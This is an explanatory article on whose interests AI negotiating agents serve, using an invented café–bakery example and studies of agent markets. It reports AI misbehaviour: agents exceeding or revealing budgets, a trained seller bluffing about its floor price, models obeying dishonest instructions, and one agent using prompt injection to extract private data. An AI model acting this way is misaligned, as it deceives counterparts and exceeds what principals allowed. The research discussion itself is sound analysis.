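# Whose interests count when AI agents negotiate on people's behalf

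## AI agents that negotiate: the people affected and the agent's objective

A negotiating agent is a computer program that bargains for a person or a firm. Researchers have built such programs for decades, mostly for markets with a fixed format for bids and replies. The agents now in use run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so they can haggle in ordinary prose. They read an offer, work out what it would mean for the person or firm they act for, and then accept it, write a counteroffer, or walk away. Some can also bind that person or firm to the result.

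Large companies already use AI agents to negotiate with their suppliers. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press article from July, Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone all do so at scale, and the resulting contracts are binding. Some of this bargaining is new. Vladimir Keil, who heads Lio, a start-up that sells purchasing agents, said in an October 2026 podcast interview that big firms lacked the staff to negotiate purchases below $50,000, so they would probably have paid a supplier's $40,000 bill without objection. Lio's agents now contest such bills, at first with a person approving each step. According to 鲍's *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, Keil puts the risk of using even an imperfect agent at close to zero, since a poor negotiator is still better than no negotiation. Keil is describing his own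 product, and his estimate considers only the buyer, although the risk might be higher for suppliers whose bills used to be paid in full.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company, which develops Claude, ran among 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they would like their agent to behave. The answers went into a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model gets before a conversation starts. The agents then posted listings, bargained and closed deals on the office messaging platform without anyone intervening or approving the deals. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees then met to hand over the goods.

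*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used exercises from business-school negotiation courses to test an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 against students who had just finished such a course. The agent did as well as the students or better. Since agents can bargain this well, it matters a good deal what they are bargaining for.

### The people a deal affects

An agent's **principal** is the person or firm it negotiates for. The **counterpart** is the person or firm on the other side, who may negotiate directly or through an agent. In Project Deal, every employee was the principal of one agent and a possible counterpart to all the others. It helps to distinguish the counterpart from their agent, because the agent loses nothing in a bad bargain.

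**Absent parties** are people affected by a deal who neither take part in the talks nor have anyone there to represent them. If a retailer and a haulier agree to use cheaper, dirtier trucks, the people who live along the road are absent parties, and people not yet born may be too.

The company that trains or runs the agent is the **provider**. It isn't a party to the deal, but it can affect how much money each party ends up with. In Project Deal, Anthropic ran several copies of the market in parallel and secretly varied which model represented whom. The same seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, represented the seller, and for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. A provider also has interests, such as selling more of its service and avoiding lawsuits, that can conflict with what the principal wants.

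### A café, a bakery and the basic terms

In this invented example, Ana runs a café and buys her bread from Ben's bakery. She has sent an AI agent to renegotiate the contract, which makes her the principal and Ben the counterpart. Under the current contract, the bread costs €2,000 a month, Ben delivers it at 08:00, and Ana pays 60 days after delivery.

How good this deal is for either of them depends on what they would do without it. Suppose the bread brings the café 3,000, so that Ana keeps 1,000 after paying Ben. If the talks broke down she would go to another bakery and keep 800. That 800 is her **reservation value**: what a party gets if there is no deal, and so the least it will accept. Ben spends 1,500 on baking and delivery and clears 500. Without Ana he would sell to a hotel and clear 300, which is his reservation value. (Negotiation textbooks call the fallback a BATNA, short for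 "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".)

So Ana would pay at most 2,200 for bread on these terms, and Ben would take no less than 1,800. The deals in between, which both prefer to walking away, make up the **zone of possible agreement**. The zone can be empty. If the hotel offered Ben enough to clear 800, he would need 2,300 from Ana, which is more than she would ever pay, and the right result would be no deal. Agents that are too ready to agree can make a deal anyway. Zhu and colleagues used a property sale with an empty zone to screen models for their tests, and kept only those that reliably walked away.

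A party's **surplus** is the value it gets from a deal minus its reservation value. At a price of 2,000, Ana's surplus is 1,000 minus 800, or 200, and Ben's is 500 minus 300, or 200. Their **joint surplus** is the sum, 400. Joint surplus includes only the gains of the parties to the deal, even if the deal affects other people.

Ana's agent and Ben can change three things: the delivery time, the payment date and the price.

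| | Ana | Ben | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus from the starting deal (08:00, 60 days) | 200 | 200 | – |
| Change if delivery moves to 05:00 | +600 | −200 | −500 |
| Change if payment moves to 10 days | −150 | +500 | 0 |
| Change for each euro added to the price | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If the van comes early, Ana can serve people on their way to work, but Ben has to pay someone to drive before dawn. If Ana pays early, Ben avoids an expensive overdraft, but she loses some cheap credit. Changing the price only moves money from one to the other.

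If Ana agrees to pay after 10 days and nothing else changes, her surplus falls to 50 and Ben's rises to 700. The joint surplus rises from 400 to 750, but Ana is worse off and has no reason to agree. If Ben also cuts the price by 250, Ana ends up with 300 and Ben with 450, so both are better off than under the original terms. A change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off is a **Pareto improvement**, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. The extra 350 of joint surplus is **value creation**. Haggling over whether Ben's discount should be 250 or 400 is **value claiming**, which means competing for a larger share. Ana and Ben could also trade early delivery for early payment, which is called logrolling.

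The last column covers the people who live next to the café. A van unloading crates at 05:00 causes them a combined loss of 500, mostly from lost sleep. They are the absent parties here, and the joint surplus does not include their loss.

### What the agent is trying to bring about

An agent that can choose among deals needs some way of ranking them. Its **objective** is what it tries to bring about, and its training, its instructions and its limits together determine what that is. Most of the positions people take on whose interests an agent should pursue fit into one line:

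Objective = S_P + a × S_C + b × E, subject to side constraints

S_P is the principal's surplus and S_C the counterpart's. E is the sum of the deal's effects on absent parties, with gains positive and losses negative, so it is −500 for any café deal with delivery at 05:00 and zero for the others. The weights a and b set how much a euro to the counterpart and a euro to an absent party count, respectively, relative to a euro to the principal. **Side constraints** are limits the agent may not cross, however much its principal would gain.

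This formula describes which deals an agent prefers, whatever produces the preference. Nobody has to type it into a language model, and no part of the model has to correspond to a. The formula helps by replacing a vague question about whose interests count with a more exact one about what a and b should be and which constraints should apply.

With a and b both at zero, the agent is a hired gun and works for Ana alone. With a at 1 and b at zero it maximises the joint surplus, treating Ana and Ben alike and the neighbours as nothing. With both weights at 1 it counts a euro the same wherever it lands. (Even this is less neutral than it looks. Measuring everything in euros means asking what people would pay, and richer people would pay more for the same night's sleep.)

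When a is between 0 and 1, an extra euro on the price changes the objective by a − 1, which is negative. On price alone, then, an agent that gives Ben's interests a weight of 0.9 pushes exactly as hard as an agent that gives them no weight. The two agents differ over terms that cost one side more than they bring the other. Suppose a clause would give Ana 100 and cost Ben 150. The agent that gives Ben's interests no weight wants the clause, while the agent with a weight of 0.9 scores it at 100 − 135 = −35 and leaves it out. A weight between 0 and 1 can stop an agent from doing wasteful damage to the counterpart, but it will not produce an even split, which requires an added constraint or a different formula.

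A developer who tunes an agent to climb a negotiation ranking is choosing values for a and b, and may do so without noticing. The head-to-head ranking in PieArena, for example, rates each model by the share of the joint surplus it wins for its own side, so the other side's gains earn it no credit. A larger share can also leave the principal with less. Sixty percent of a joint surplus of 400 is 240, and half of 750 is 375, yet the ranking favours the first result. Zhu and colleagues also measure how often each model lies and, in games between two copies of the same model, the size of the joint surplus. But both the share and the total cover only the two negotiating sides.

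Even the hired gun has to take some account of Ben, because Ben can say no. A deal needs his signature, so his surplus cannot fall below zero (provided he understands what he is signing). Unlike a weight on his interests, this veto guarantees him only his reservation value, and his interests enter the agent's calculation only as a constraint. The constraint can still be quite effective. PYMNTS describes a competition run by researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One entrant had instructions that "fairness or perception does not matter — only winning", and its counterparts routinely walked away. A much more successful entrant, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport first and then use what it learned to claim value. It also scored well on how satisfied its counterparts were. Its warmth was a tactic that an agent with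 a = 0 could adopt just as readily, so good manners are little evidence of how much weight an agent gives to the other side.

Ana's neighbours can't block the deal by refusing to sign it, because their signatures aren't needed. If b is zero and no constraint covers them, the 500 they lose has no effect on the negotiation.

However large the weight b is, a big enough gain for Ana and Ben will outweigh the harm to the neighbours, whereas a constraint, such as a rule against deliveries before 06:00, holds however large the gain. Zhu and colleagues model a negotiator's deal breakers similarly, giving any agreement that violates one a value of minus infinity. At present, the limits that companies give their agents mostly protect the principal. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that in November Amazon began letting business customers give purchasing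 agents a budget for certain products and set rules on which purchases need a person's approval. An Amazon vice president told Shao that setting these limits is up to the buyer. The agents buy software without negotiating, but a negotiating agent could have limits of the same form. A buyer has good reason to cap spending, but much less reason to add a rule that protects the seller, and even less to add one that protects the seller's neighbours.

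Such rules could also come from the law or from the provider, though at least one provider seems undecided. The *Financial Times* reported in October that Anthropic was asking law firms how an agent should represent a client in a negotiation. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish article that cites the report, also describes an experiment in which Anthropic in effect tried two values of a. In September 2026, 201 Anthropic employees at six offices swapped books through Claude agents. Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to make sure that everyone, not just their own user, got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the company's cheapest model with a stronger one made six times as much difference. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) likewise reports that the model mattered more than the instructions.

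On this evidence, a principal loses very little when its agent is told to care about the other side. But a book swap is a weak test, because people who like different books can often all get ones they want, which leaves the two kinds of agent little to disagree about. The agents would differ more if they were dividing a fixed sum of money between a café and a bakery. The instructions may also have barely changed how the agents behaved, in which case the value of *a* in the prompt differs from the value the agent acts on.

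## How an agent learns what its principal wants, and where it departs from it

Ana knows roughly what she wants from her bread contract, but her agent starts without that information. She tells it some of what she wants when she sets it up, and it guesses the rest. Its training and the choices of the company that sells it also affect how it acts. At any of these points, the agent can miss something Ana cares about or begin to serve somebody else's interests.

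### What a short interview picks up

Few people could write down how many euros an earlier delivery is worth to them, so a system has to infer it from what they say or choose. Researchers call this **preference elicitation**. Anthropic's markets do it through a chat, which took about five minutes in the company's book exchange of September 2026. Each participant in the exchange also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agent had understood their preferences. Anthropic reports that an agent's ranking matched its person's on 61% of pairs, and calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the average agent got about 27 right, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance.

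Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they were trading for. The participants did worse as a result, though perhaps nobody could learn much more about a stranger's taste in books in five minutes.

The same thing can happen to Ana. Suppose she tells her agent to get the price down but doesn't say when she likes to pay. Ben offers €100 off if she pays after 10 days. As far as the agent knows, she gains €100. But the lost credit costs her €150, so she ends up €50 worse off than under her old contract. The agent is maximising its estimate of her surplus, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the interview. More bargaining can make this worse, because an agent that searches many possible deals for the highest estimate tends to choose one whose value it has overestimated.

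The interview can also miss other people's interests. An interview about goods, prices and negotiating style, like the one in Project Deal, gives Ana no reason to mention her neighbours. She may well care about them, since some of them buy her coffee, but the van currently comes at 08:00, so she isn't thinking about their sleep. It becomes an issue only when somebody proposes 05:00, and by then the agent is negotiating without her.

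The agent can guess what Ana would say, or it can ask her. Anthropic is weighing how often an agent should check back with its user during a negotiation, according to *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* story about the company's talks with law firms. Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. A signature would help settle who authorised what, but it would help the neighbours less, because Ana can only sign off on questions that somebody has already thought of.

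### Budgets that agents reveal or exceed

A spending limit should be easy for an agent to learn, because the principal can state it as a single number. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how agents handle such a limit. They collected 100 real products, from electronics to cars and houses, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o estimate what each had cost the seller. One model then acted as the buyer's agent and another as the seller's. Both saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent saw the estimated cost. The buyer's agent had instructions to get the lowest price it could, accept nothing above its budget, and keep the budget private unless it had to reveal it.

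Nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, each acted as both buyer and seller in negotiations over 50 of the products, with at most 30 rounds per negotiation. The researchers set the buyer's budget at five levels: 20% above the retail price, at the retail price, halfway between retail and cost, at cost, and 20% below cost. At the lowest level there is no sensible deal, and the buyer's agent should end the negotiation.

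Some agents bought anyway, going over the buyer's budget in anywhere from 0.36% of cases for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes one such purchase, in which the buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000 and the agent closed at $900. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, which is where a real person could least afford it. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest bargainer of the nine and still overspent in 2.73% of cases.

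With generous budgets, the agents lost money in a different way. Many of them told the seller their budget as soon as it asked. The seller then made offers near that figure, sometimes above the retail price, and some buyers' agents accepted without objecting. Agents with more to spend also tended to settle as soon as an offer was under the limit. The average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across the five budget levels. Part of that gap arises because an agent whose budget is below the retail price has to get a discount to stay within it. But the agents were told to get the lowest possible price, and the size of the buyer's budget should not have changed that goal.

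If Ana's agent mentions that she would pay up to €2,200, Ben has good reason to ask for that amount, and if the agent accepts, he gets the whole joint surplus. An agent that is content with any price within her limit behaves, on price, as though the weight a on Ben's interests were 1, even though nobody asked it to care about Ben and it may not represent his interests in any way.

A program can enforce a budget from outside the model. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a program that blocked any bid above a simulated buyer's budget and made the model try again. Instructions such as "bargain hard" or "don't reveal this unless necessary" are much harder to check this way, because they call for judgement in the middle of a conversation. The counterpart may also try to undermine that judgement. 凤凰网 reports that, in negotiations Michelle Vaccaro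 of Harvard Business School ran between AI agents, one agent tried to extract private information from another by prompt injection, which means planting text that a model will mistake for an instruction.

### Concessions that come from training

Companies commonly finish training a chat model with **reinforcement learning from human feedback**, in which people compare the model's answers and training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. People tend to prefer polite and cooperative answers, and Liu and colleagues argue that a model trained this way gives too much away when it negotiates. Some models do give too much away. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's office, and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

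It is harder to say how much of this comes from training for politeness. Liu and colleagues take that part of their argument from earlier research, and their training experiment tests what happens when a model learns from profit instead. In their set-up a seller with one product talks to three buyers in separate, private conversations and has too few messages to finish all three. After a deal at or above cost, the seller's reward is

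Reward = (price − cost) / (list price − cost), up to a maximum of 1.

The agent gets a reward of 0 if there is no deal and −1 if it breaks a rule, for example by selling at a loss. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, on this reward for 72 steps.

At the start, the model offered or accepted a price below its own cost in about a quarter of negotiations. Twelve steps later it had almost stopped. It then learned to close more deals, at prices still barely above cost. From about step 30 it began to sound out all three buyers, work out which one had the most to spend, and hold out for more. In the deals it closed, its share of the gap between cost and list price rose from about 0.07 to 0.68. For one product, a stroller accessory that cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99, those shares would mean selling prices of $19.89 and $29.79.

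So a provider can train away much of the counterpart's gain. But the low starting point is weak evidence that the untrained model was being nice. The buyers it faced had already been trained to bargain. An agreeable seller should also have closed many cheap deals, but the untrained model closed fewer deals than the trained one. It sold below cost a quarter of the time, which looks at least as much like losing track of a number as like generosity.

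The reward has no term for the buyer, which amounts to setting a at zero, and no term for honesty. In a transcript that Liu and colleagues print, the trained seller tells one buyer "I cannot go below $34.99," though its rules allowed it to go down to $18.75. Whoever wrote the reward chose whether to discourage such bluffs. Human hagglers often bluff like this, and Ana might not mind. But she might be appalled to learn that her café had said it to Ben, from whom she has to buy bread again next month.

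### Disloyalty, or a fair guess at what the principal wants

In the book exchange, according to 凤凰网, some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their person had ranked lower, so that every agent could bring one home. The people running the experiment, not the principals, had instructed half of the agents to look after everyone. If those were the agents that gave way, they were following instructions rather than being kind unprompted. The agents that accepted lower-ranked books may also not have known the ranking. 凤凰网 describes employees handing their agents a ranked list, but Anthropic's own account describes the ranking as a way to score how well each agent represented its person. An agent that had only the chat to go on would have had to guess which books its person preferred.

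Suppose an agent, unprompted, accepted a worse book for its participant so that the other side could get a better one. The objection is that the participant sent it to get a good book, and the sacrifice wasn't the agent's to make. The participant would probably never find out, because a disappointing book looks the same whether the agent was unlucky or generous. And if the other side's agent was ruthless, the sacrifice benefited someone whose agent would not have done the same in return.

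But this was a book swap among colleagues, and Anthropic says the goal was for everyone to take home a summer read they would enjoy. Most people at such an event would take their third choice if it spared a colleague from leaving with nothing, and a friend who went in their place would probably do the same without asking them first.

Both readings can be right about different principals. People generally care about others to some extent, and that concern is part of what they want. For Ana it might look like this:

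What Ana wants = S_P + a_Ana × S_C + b_Ana × E

Here a_Ana and b_Ana are the weights that Ana would give to Ben's surplus and to the neighbours' losses if she thought about it. An agent is loyal, in the everyday sense rather than the legal one that applies to human agents, when its own weights match hers. It can therefore fail her by bargaining too hard as well as too softly. If Ana has bought from Ben for ten years and wants his bakery to survive, an agent that pushes him to the lowest price he would accept has misjudged what she wants.

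The agent seldom knows a_Ana or b_Ana, so it has to infer them from the setting. Mild concern for everyone is a good guess at a book swap, but a poor one in a price negotiation where the principal has said nothing, because people who send someone to bargain for them usually expect them to bargain. The tungsten cubes are an easy case, since the owner almost certainly wouldn't want the shopkeeper agent to knowingly sell at a loss to people who are teasing it, even if the owner never said so.

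It would help if agents reported their concessions. An agent could do this in one line, such as "I took your third choice because otherwise someone would have gone home without a book," and a principal who objects could correct it for next time. A generous agent is hard to trust if it doesn't report its concessions, even when it guessed correctly what its principal wanted.

### Keeping the principal involved

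Ana could also look at each proposal before it goes out. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared ways of arranging this in an experiment with 243 people, whom they put into 81 groups of three. Each player held coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and knew only their own values. Over nine turns they proposed swaps to one another. Every group played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each, always running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

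- The Advisor suggested a move, which the player could accept or change.
- The Coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- The Delegate made the move itself, and the player had no veto.

Players could ignore the help on any turn, and nobody could see whether the others were using it.

When asked which kind of help they would want in another game, 44% of the players chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted none. Yet the groups with access to the Delegate earned the most. The researchers scored each group by the share of the greatest possible gain it achieved. Groups without AI averaged 0.537. Access to the Delegate added 0.084 to the score, compared with 0.026 for the Coach and 0.006 for the Advisor.

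The paper's abstract describes the Delegate's effect as significant, which is too strong. Testing three kinds of help made it more likely that at least one would appear to work by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, the p-value was 0.10, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The estimated gain per person, 0.028, was even less certain. The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to play with or without AI.

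In the Advisor games, accepted trades that began as AI proposals created an average joint surplus of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for those that players thought up themselves. But players changed 29% of the offers they had asked the Advisor for, more often making the trade smaller than larger. In 96% of cases, players with the Coach stuck to their first decision on whether to accept an offer. Zhu, Thain and colleagues call this a "human filter" and credit the Delegate's results to its absence. Some of this filtering may have been due to haste, since players had 60 seconds per turn and the AI took more than ten of them.

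The filter may have been removing uneven offers, since players without AI in the earlier study had favoured cautious, even swaps such as one chip for one chip. Such swaps are wasteful by the experiment's measure, which counts only the value of the chips. But if a player wanted to seem fair to two strangers, changing the AI's offer gave it information about that player's wishes that the chip values left out. Zhu, Thain and colleagues make the related point that such offers build trust in relationships that last longer than a nine-turn game. Ana does the equivalent when she sees the 05:00 delivery on her screen before Ben does and crosses it out. If she used a delegate, she would learn about the delivery only when the neighbours complained.

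The experiment also suggests that people who don't use an agent can benefit when others do. In the Delegate games, players who never had the AI make a proposal scored 0.218 on average, 21.6% more than players in the groups without AI and slightly more than the people who used the Delegate, who scored 0.201. Taken at face value, these results mean that the agents proposed better trades without keeping the extra gains for their users.

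However, this difference also failed to reach significance after correction (p = 0.16), and players had chosen whether to use the Delegate, so the better bargainers may have preferred to play by hand. The Advisor games contained about as many good AI proposals as the Delegate games, yet players in them who didn't use the Advisor did no better than people without AI. For this reason, the researchers think that self-selection explains at least part of the result. The evidence is compatible with either a real benefit to non-users or no benefit.

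### The provider's own interest

Ana's agent is also a product. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect firms to compete to design, deploy and monetize AI agents. Whether the provider's interests conflict with Ana's depends largely on how it makes money. A flat monthly fee creates little conflict. If the provider takes a commission from bakeries, it earns more by steering her towards the bakeries that pay.

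In *The Automated but Risky Game*, some buyers' agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one, until they reached the 30-round limit. Weaker models with low budgets did this most, so the cause was probably limited ability rather than deliberate design. But a provider that charges by usage earns more from long negotiations, so it has less reason to fix the problem quickly.

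Providers also sell weaker and stronger models, and the choice of model affects the price a user gets. Zhu, Sun and colleagues compared negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models in their study, with negotiations in which one side used a weaker model. Buyers with the weaker agent paid 1 to 2% more, and sellers with the weaker agent received 7 to 14% less. (The paper describes this as lost profit, but the figures are for price. Profit is only part of the price, so sellers must have lost a larger percentage of their profit.) If Ben upgrades his agent, then, Ana has a reason to upgrade hers. The two upgrades roughly cancel out on price, but the provider is paid for both.

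Another problem arises if Ana and Ben use the same provider, as everyone did in Anthropic's markets. Ana's agent has the highest price she would pay and Ben's has the lowest he would take, and the same company may store both numbers. A human broker who had both would be expected to explain the conflict of interest. So far these worries rest mostly on incentives, and a provider also has a strong reason to behave, since people would stop using an agent they caught working for someone else. But that reason depends on people being able to catch it, and Ana sees only one contract at one price, so she can't know what a more faithful agent would have got her.

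### How delegating changes what people ask for

Ana's wishes may change because an agent will carry them out. Two groups of researchers have studied this, and their results seem to conflict.

Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch found that people act more fairly through agents. Their 2018 paper, *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents*, reports four experiments. One used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. People who programmed an agent to play for them made fairer offers than people who played directly. Fear of rejection could explain generous offers in that game, so the researchers also used the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps their own share even if the other player rejects the offer. People who used agents made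 fairer offers in that game too.

People using agents were also less willing to accept unfair offers, and in a negotiation they reached fewer agreements with unfair counterparts. De Melo and colleagues think this happens because programming an agent makes people take a broader view, consider the other side and rely on social norms. In support, they found that people who decided in advance what to do in each situation became fairer even without an agent.

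*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. When they reported it themselves, about 95% were honest. When they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, such as which number to report after each roll, about 75% were honest. When they instead picked the data the machine would learn from, about half were. When they only set a dial between accuracy and profit, which let the machine misreport rolls without being explicitly told to, fewer than one in five stayed honest.

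The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. An unfair offer in the ultimatum game takes money from the other player, whereas a false die report takes it from the researchers' budget, which many people will find easier to live with. A person can also care about fairness and be relaxed about honesty. The instructions took different forms too. De Melo's participants had to decide what their agent would do in particular situations, so they had to look at an unfair split and choose it. Köbis's participants who used the dial didn't have to look at any particular false report. But the form of the instructions can't fully explain the difference, because the people who wrote explicit rules for the die rolls still cheated more than those who reported for themselves.

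Negotiating agents share features with both designs. There is a person on the other side, as in the ultimatum game. But Ana gives her agent only a few sentences about what she hopes to get, and "get me the best price you can" is much closer to the dial than to a list of rules. She never has to tell the agent to invent a cheaper offer from another bakery. If it does, she may not know, and she may prefer not to know.

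Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, for language models and for human agents. People did not always make more dishonest requests of the models, but the models, now more than a year old, carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the human agents did. Warnings added to the models' prompts reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. If Ana told an employee to lie to Ben about a rival bakery, the employee might refuse, or lie so badly that Ben noticed. That reluctance protects Ben even when Ana gives his interests no weight, and he would mostly lose that protection if she used a model like the ones in these studies.

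## How trading across issues creates value

An agent negotiating with Ben for Ana needs to learn about Ben, even if it knows exactly what Ana wants. If price is the only issue, the agent needs to know the worst price Ben will accept. If delivery times and payment dates are also open, it needs to know which issue matters most to him, because Ana's best deal usually involves giving him what he wants on that issue in return for something else.

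Richard Walton and Robert McKersie, who studied how unions and employers bargain, distinguished two kinds of bargaining in *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965). They called the contest over shares, or value claiming, **distributive bargaining**, and the search for terms that create value **integrative bargaining**. Most negotiations involve both.

In the early 1980s, the psychologist Dean Pruitt described several routes to an integrative agreement. The best known is **logrolling**, in which each side gives way on the issue it cares less about in return for the one it cares more about. The term comes from politics, where legislators trade votes for each other's bills. Another route, which Pruitt called bridging, is to find a new option that gives both sides what they mainly wanted. If Ana had an oven, Ben could bring half-baked loaves in the afternoon for her to finish at dawn,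 and nobody would have to drive at 05:00. The parties can also bring new issues into the talks, or improve a deal after they have signed it. Logrolling is the easiest of these to study in an experiment because it needs only the issues already under negotiation.

### Early delivery in exchange for early payment

Suppose Ana and Ben leave the price at €2,000 and discuss only the delivery time and the payment date.

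| Terms at a price of €2,000 | Ana's surplus | Ben's surplus | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00, 60 days (current contract) | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 05:00, 60 days | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| 08:00, 10 days | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| 06:30, 35 days (halfway on both) | 425 | 350 | 775 |
| 05:00, 10 days | 650 | 500 | 1,150 |

If Ben agrees to deliver at 05:00 and gets nothing in return, his surplus falls to zero. He would do just as well selling to the hotel, so he has no reason to sign. Zhu and colleagues count a deal as possible only if both sides strictly gain from it, since a party that gains nothing may prefer to skip the effort and the risk. If Ana agrees to pay after 10 days and gets nothing in return, she loses 150. Neither concession makes sense alone, but together they add 600 − 150 = 450 for Ana and 500 − 200 = 300 for Ben. The joint surplus rises from 400 to 1,150, not counting the neighbours'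 loss of 500.

Many people would instead split the difference on each issue, which feels fair and doesn't require knowing what the other side wants. The van would come at 06:30 and Ana would pay after 35 days. If half of each change brings half of its gain or loss, the joint surplus is only 775, and both are worse off than under the full trade. In practice, the gains and losses may not be proportional. If Ana's commuters come in at 06:00, bread at 06:30 is too late for them, though Ben still has to pay a driver to get up early.

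*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes testing language models with the same temptation. Two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent values a unit of A at 2 and a unit of B at 1, and the other has the reverse values. Splitting both goods evenly gives each agent a total value of 150. If each agent instead takes all of the good it prefers, the outcome is still equal, but each gets 200.

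Researchers often score deals by whether they lie on the **Pareto frontier**, the set of deals that can't be made better for one side without making them worse for the other. With the price fixed, 05:00 delivery with payment after 60 days is on the frontier even though it leaves Ben with no surplus, because any change that helps him hurts Ana. So a deal on the frontier can be lopsided, and it can have a smaller joint surplus than another deal. If the price is also negotiable, only the terms worth 1,150 remain on the frontier, because whoever gains from switching to them gains enough to compensate the other in cash.

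David Lax and James Sebenius, in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), stressed that value often comes from differences between negotiators, not just from what they have in common. Ana and Ben can trade over the payment date because his overdraft costs more than her credit. People can also trade on different expectations. In one of the PieArena exercises, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm that needs a regulator's approval to make much money from it. The inventor thinks approval is likely and the firm doubts it. Suppose they put the chances at 60% and 20%. A bonus of €100, payable only on approval, is then worth €60 to the inventor and costs the firm an expected €20, so by their own estimates it creates €40 of value. But the bonus only moves money between them, and they can't both be right about the odds, so at least one side is getting a worse deal than it thinks. Ana and Ben's trade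 doesn't have this problem, because their costs really do differ.

### A selfish agent also needs to know what Ben wants

None of this requires Ana's agent to care about Ben. The task of a hired gun is to

maximise S_P, subject to S_C ≥ 0.

Under the current delivery and payment terms, the most the agent can get for Ana is 400, by pushing the price down to €1,800. If it first trades early delivery for early payment, it could in principle push the price down to €1,500 and get her 1,150. Ana's surplus equals the joint surplus minus what Ben keeps, so an agent that can adjust the price has a selfish reason to maximize the joint surplus. It will want the same delivery time and payment date as an agent that counts Ben's gains fully (a = 1), and the two will differ only over the price.

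To find these terms, the selfish agent has to work out that Ben gains more from early payment than he loses from the dawn delivery. It considers his priorities only to predict what he will accept. In the 1980s, Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin made a similar distinction for people, between genuine concern for the other side and strategic concern, which lasts only as long as the other side's satisfaction is useful.

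This incentive to understand Ben extends only to costs he will notice and charge for. If a clause is worth €100 to Ana and costs Ben €150, a selfish agent will drop it when Ben asks for €150 to accept it. If he has overlooked the clause, the agent has no reason to point it out. And since the neighbours can't refuse the deal, the agent has no need to find out how much the van harms them, however well it learns to understand Ben.

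### The negotiator's dilemma

The two sides could find the trade most easily by telling each other what each term is worth to them. Negotiators often withhold this information. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes this as a recurring obstacle to integrative deals. Negotiators have good reason to be guarded, because the facts that help two sides create value also help each of them claim more of it. Lax and Sebenius called this the **negotiator's dilemma**.

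Here is how it might look for Ana and Ben, with Ana's surplus first in each pair:

| | Ben is open | Ben conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent is open | 650 / 500 | 50 / 1,100 |
| Ana's agent conceals | 1,100 / 50 | 200 / 200 |

If both sides are open, they trade early delivery for early payment and keep the price the same. If only Ana's agent is open, Ben learns how much the new terms are worth to her and how little she would get elsewhere. He raises the price to €2,600, which leaves her a surplus of 50, and threatens to sell to the hotel if she refuses. If only Ben is open, her agent can use the same tactic to push the price down to €1,550. If both sides conceal their interests, neither finds the trade and the old contract continues.

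Ana's agent does better by concealing, whatever Ben does. It gets 1,100 instead of 650 if he is open, and 200 instead of 50 if he isn't. Ben faces the same incentive. If both agents conceal, they get 200 each instead of the 650 and 500 they could have had by being open, a structure game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

Openness comes in degrees, so the choice is usually less stark than in the table. For Ben to see the trade, he needs to hear only that Ana would pay early if the bread came early. He doesn't need to know that early bread is worth 600 to her, let alone that she could get 800 from another bakery. An agent that volunteers its principal's spending limit, as many of the buyers' agents in *The Automated but Risky Game* did, makes it much easier for the other side to claim value but does very little to help it find a trade. The two sides can also take turns, each revealing something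 small and waiting to see whether the other responds in kind. And because Ana and Ben do business every month, either would suffer later for taking advantage of the other.

### Offering several packages at once

Another partial way out is to make **multiple equivalent simultaneous offers**: several packages that the side proposing them values equally. Ana's agent might offer Ben these three:

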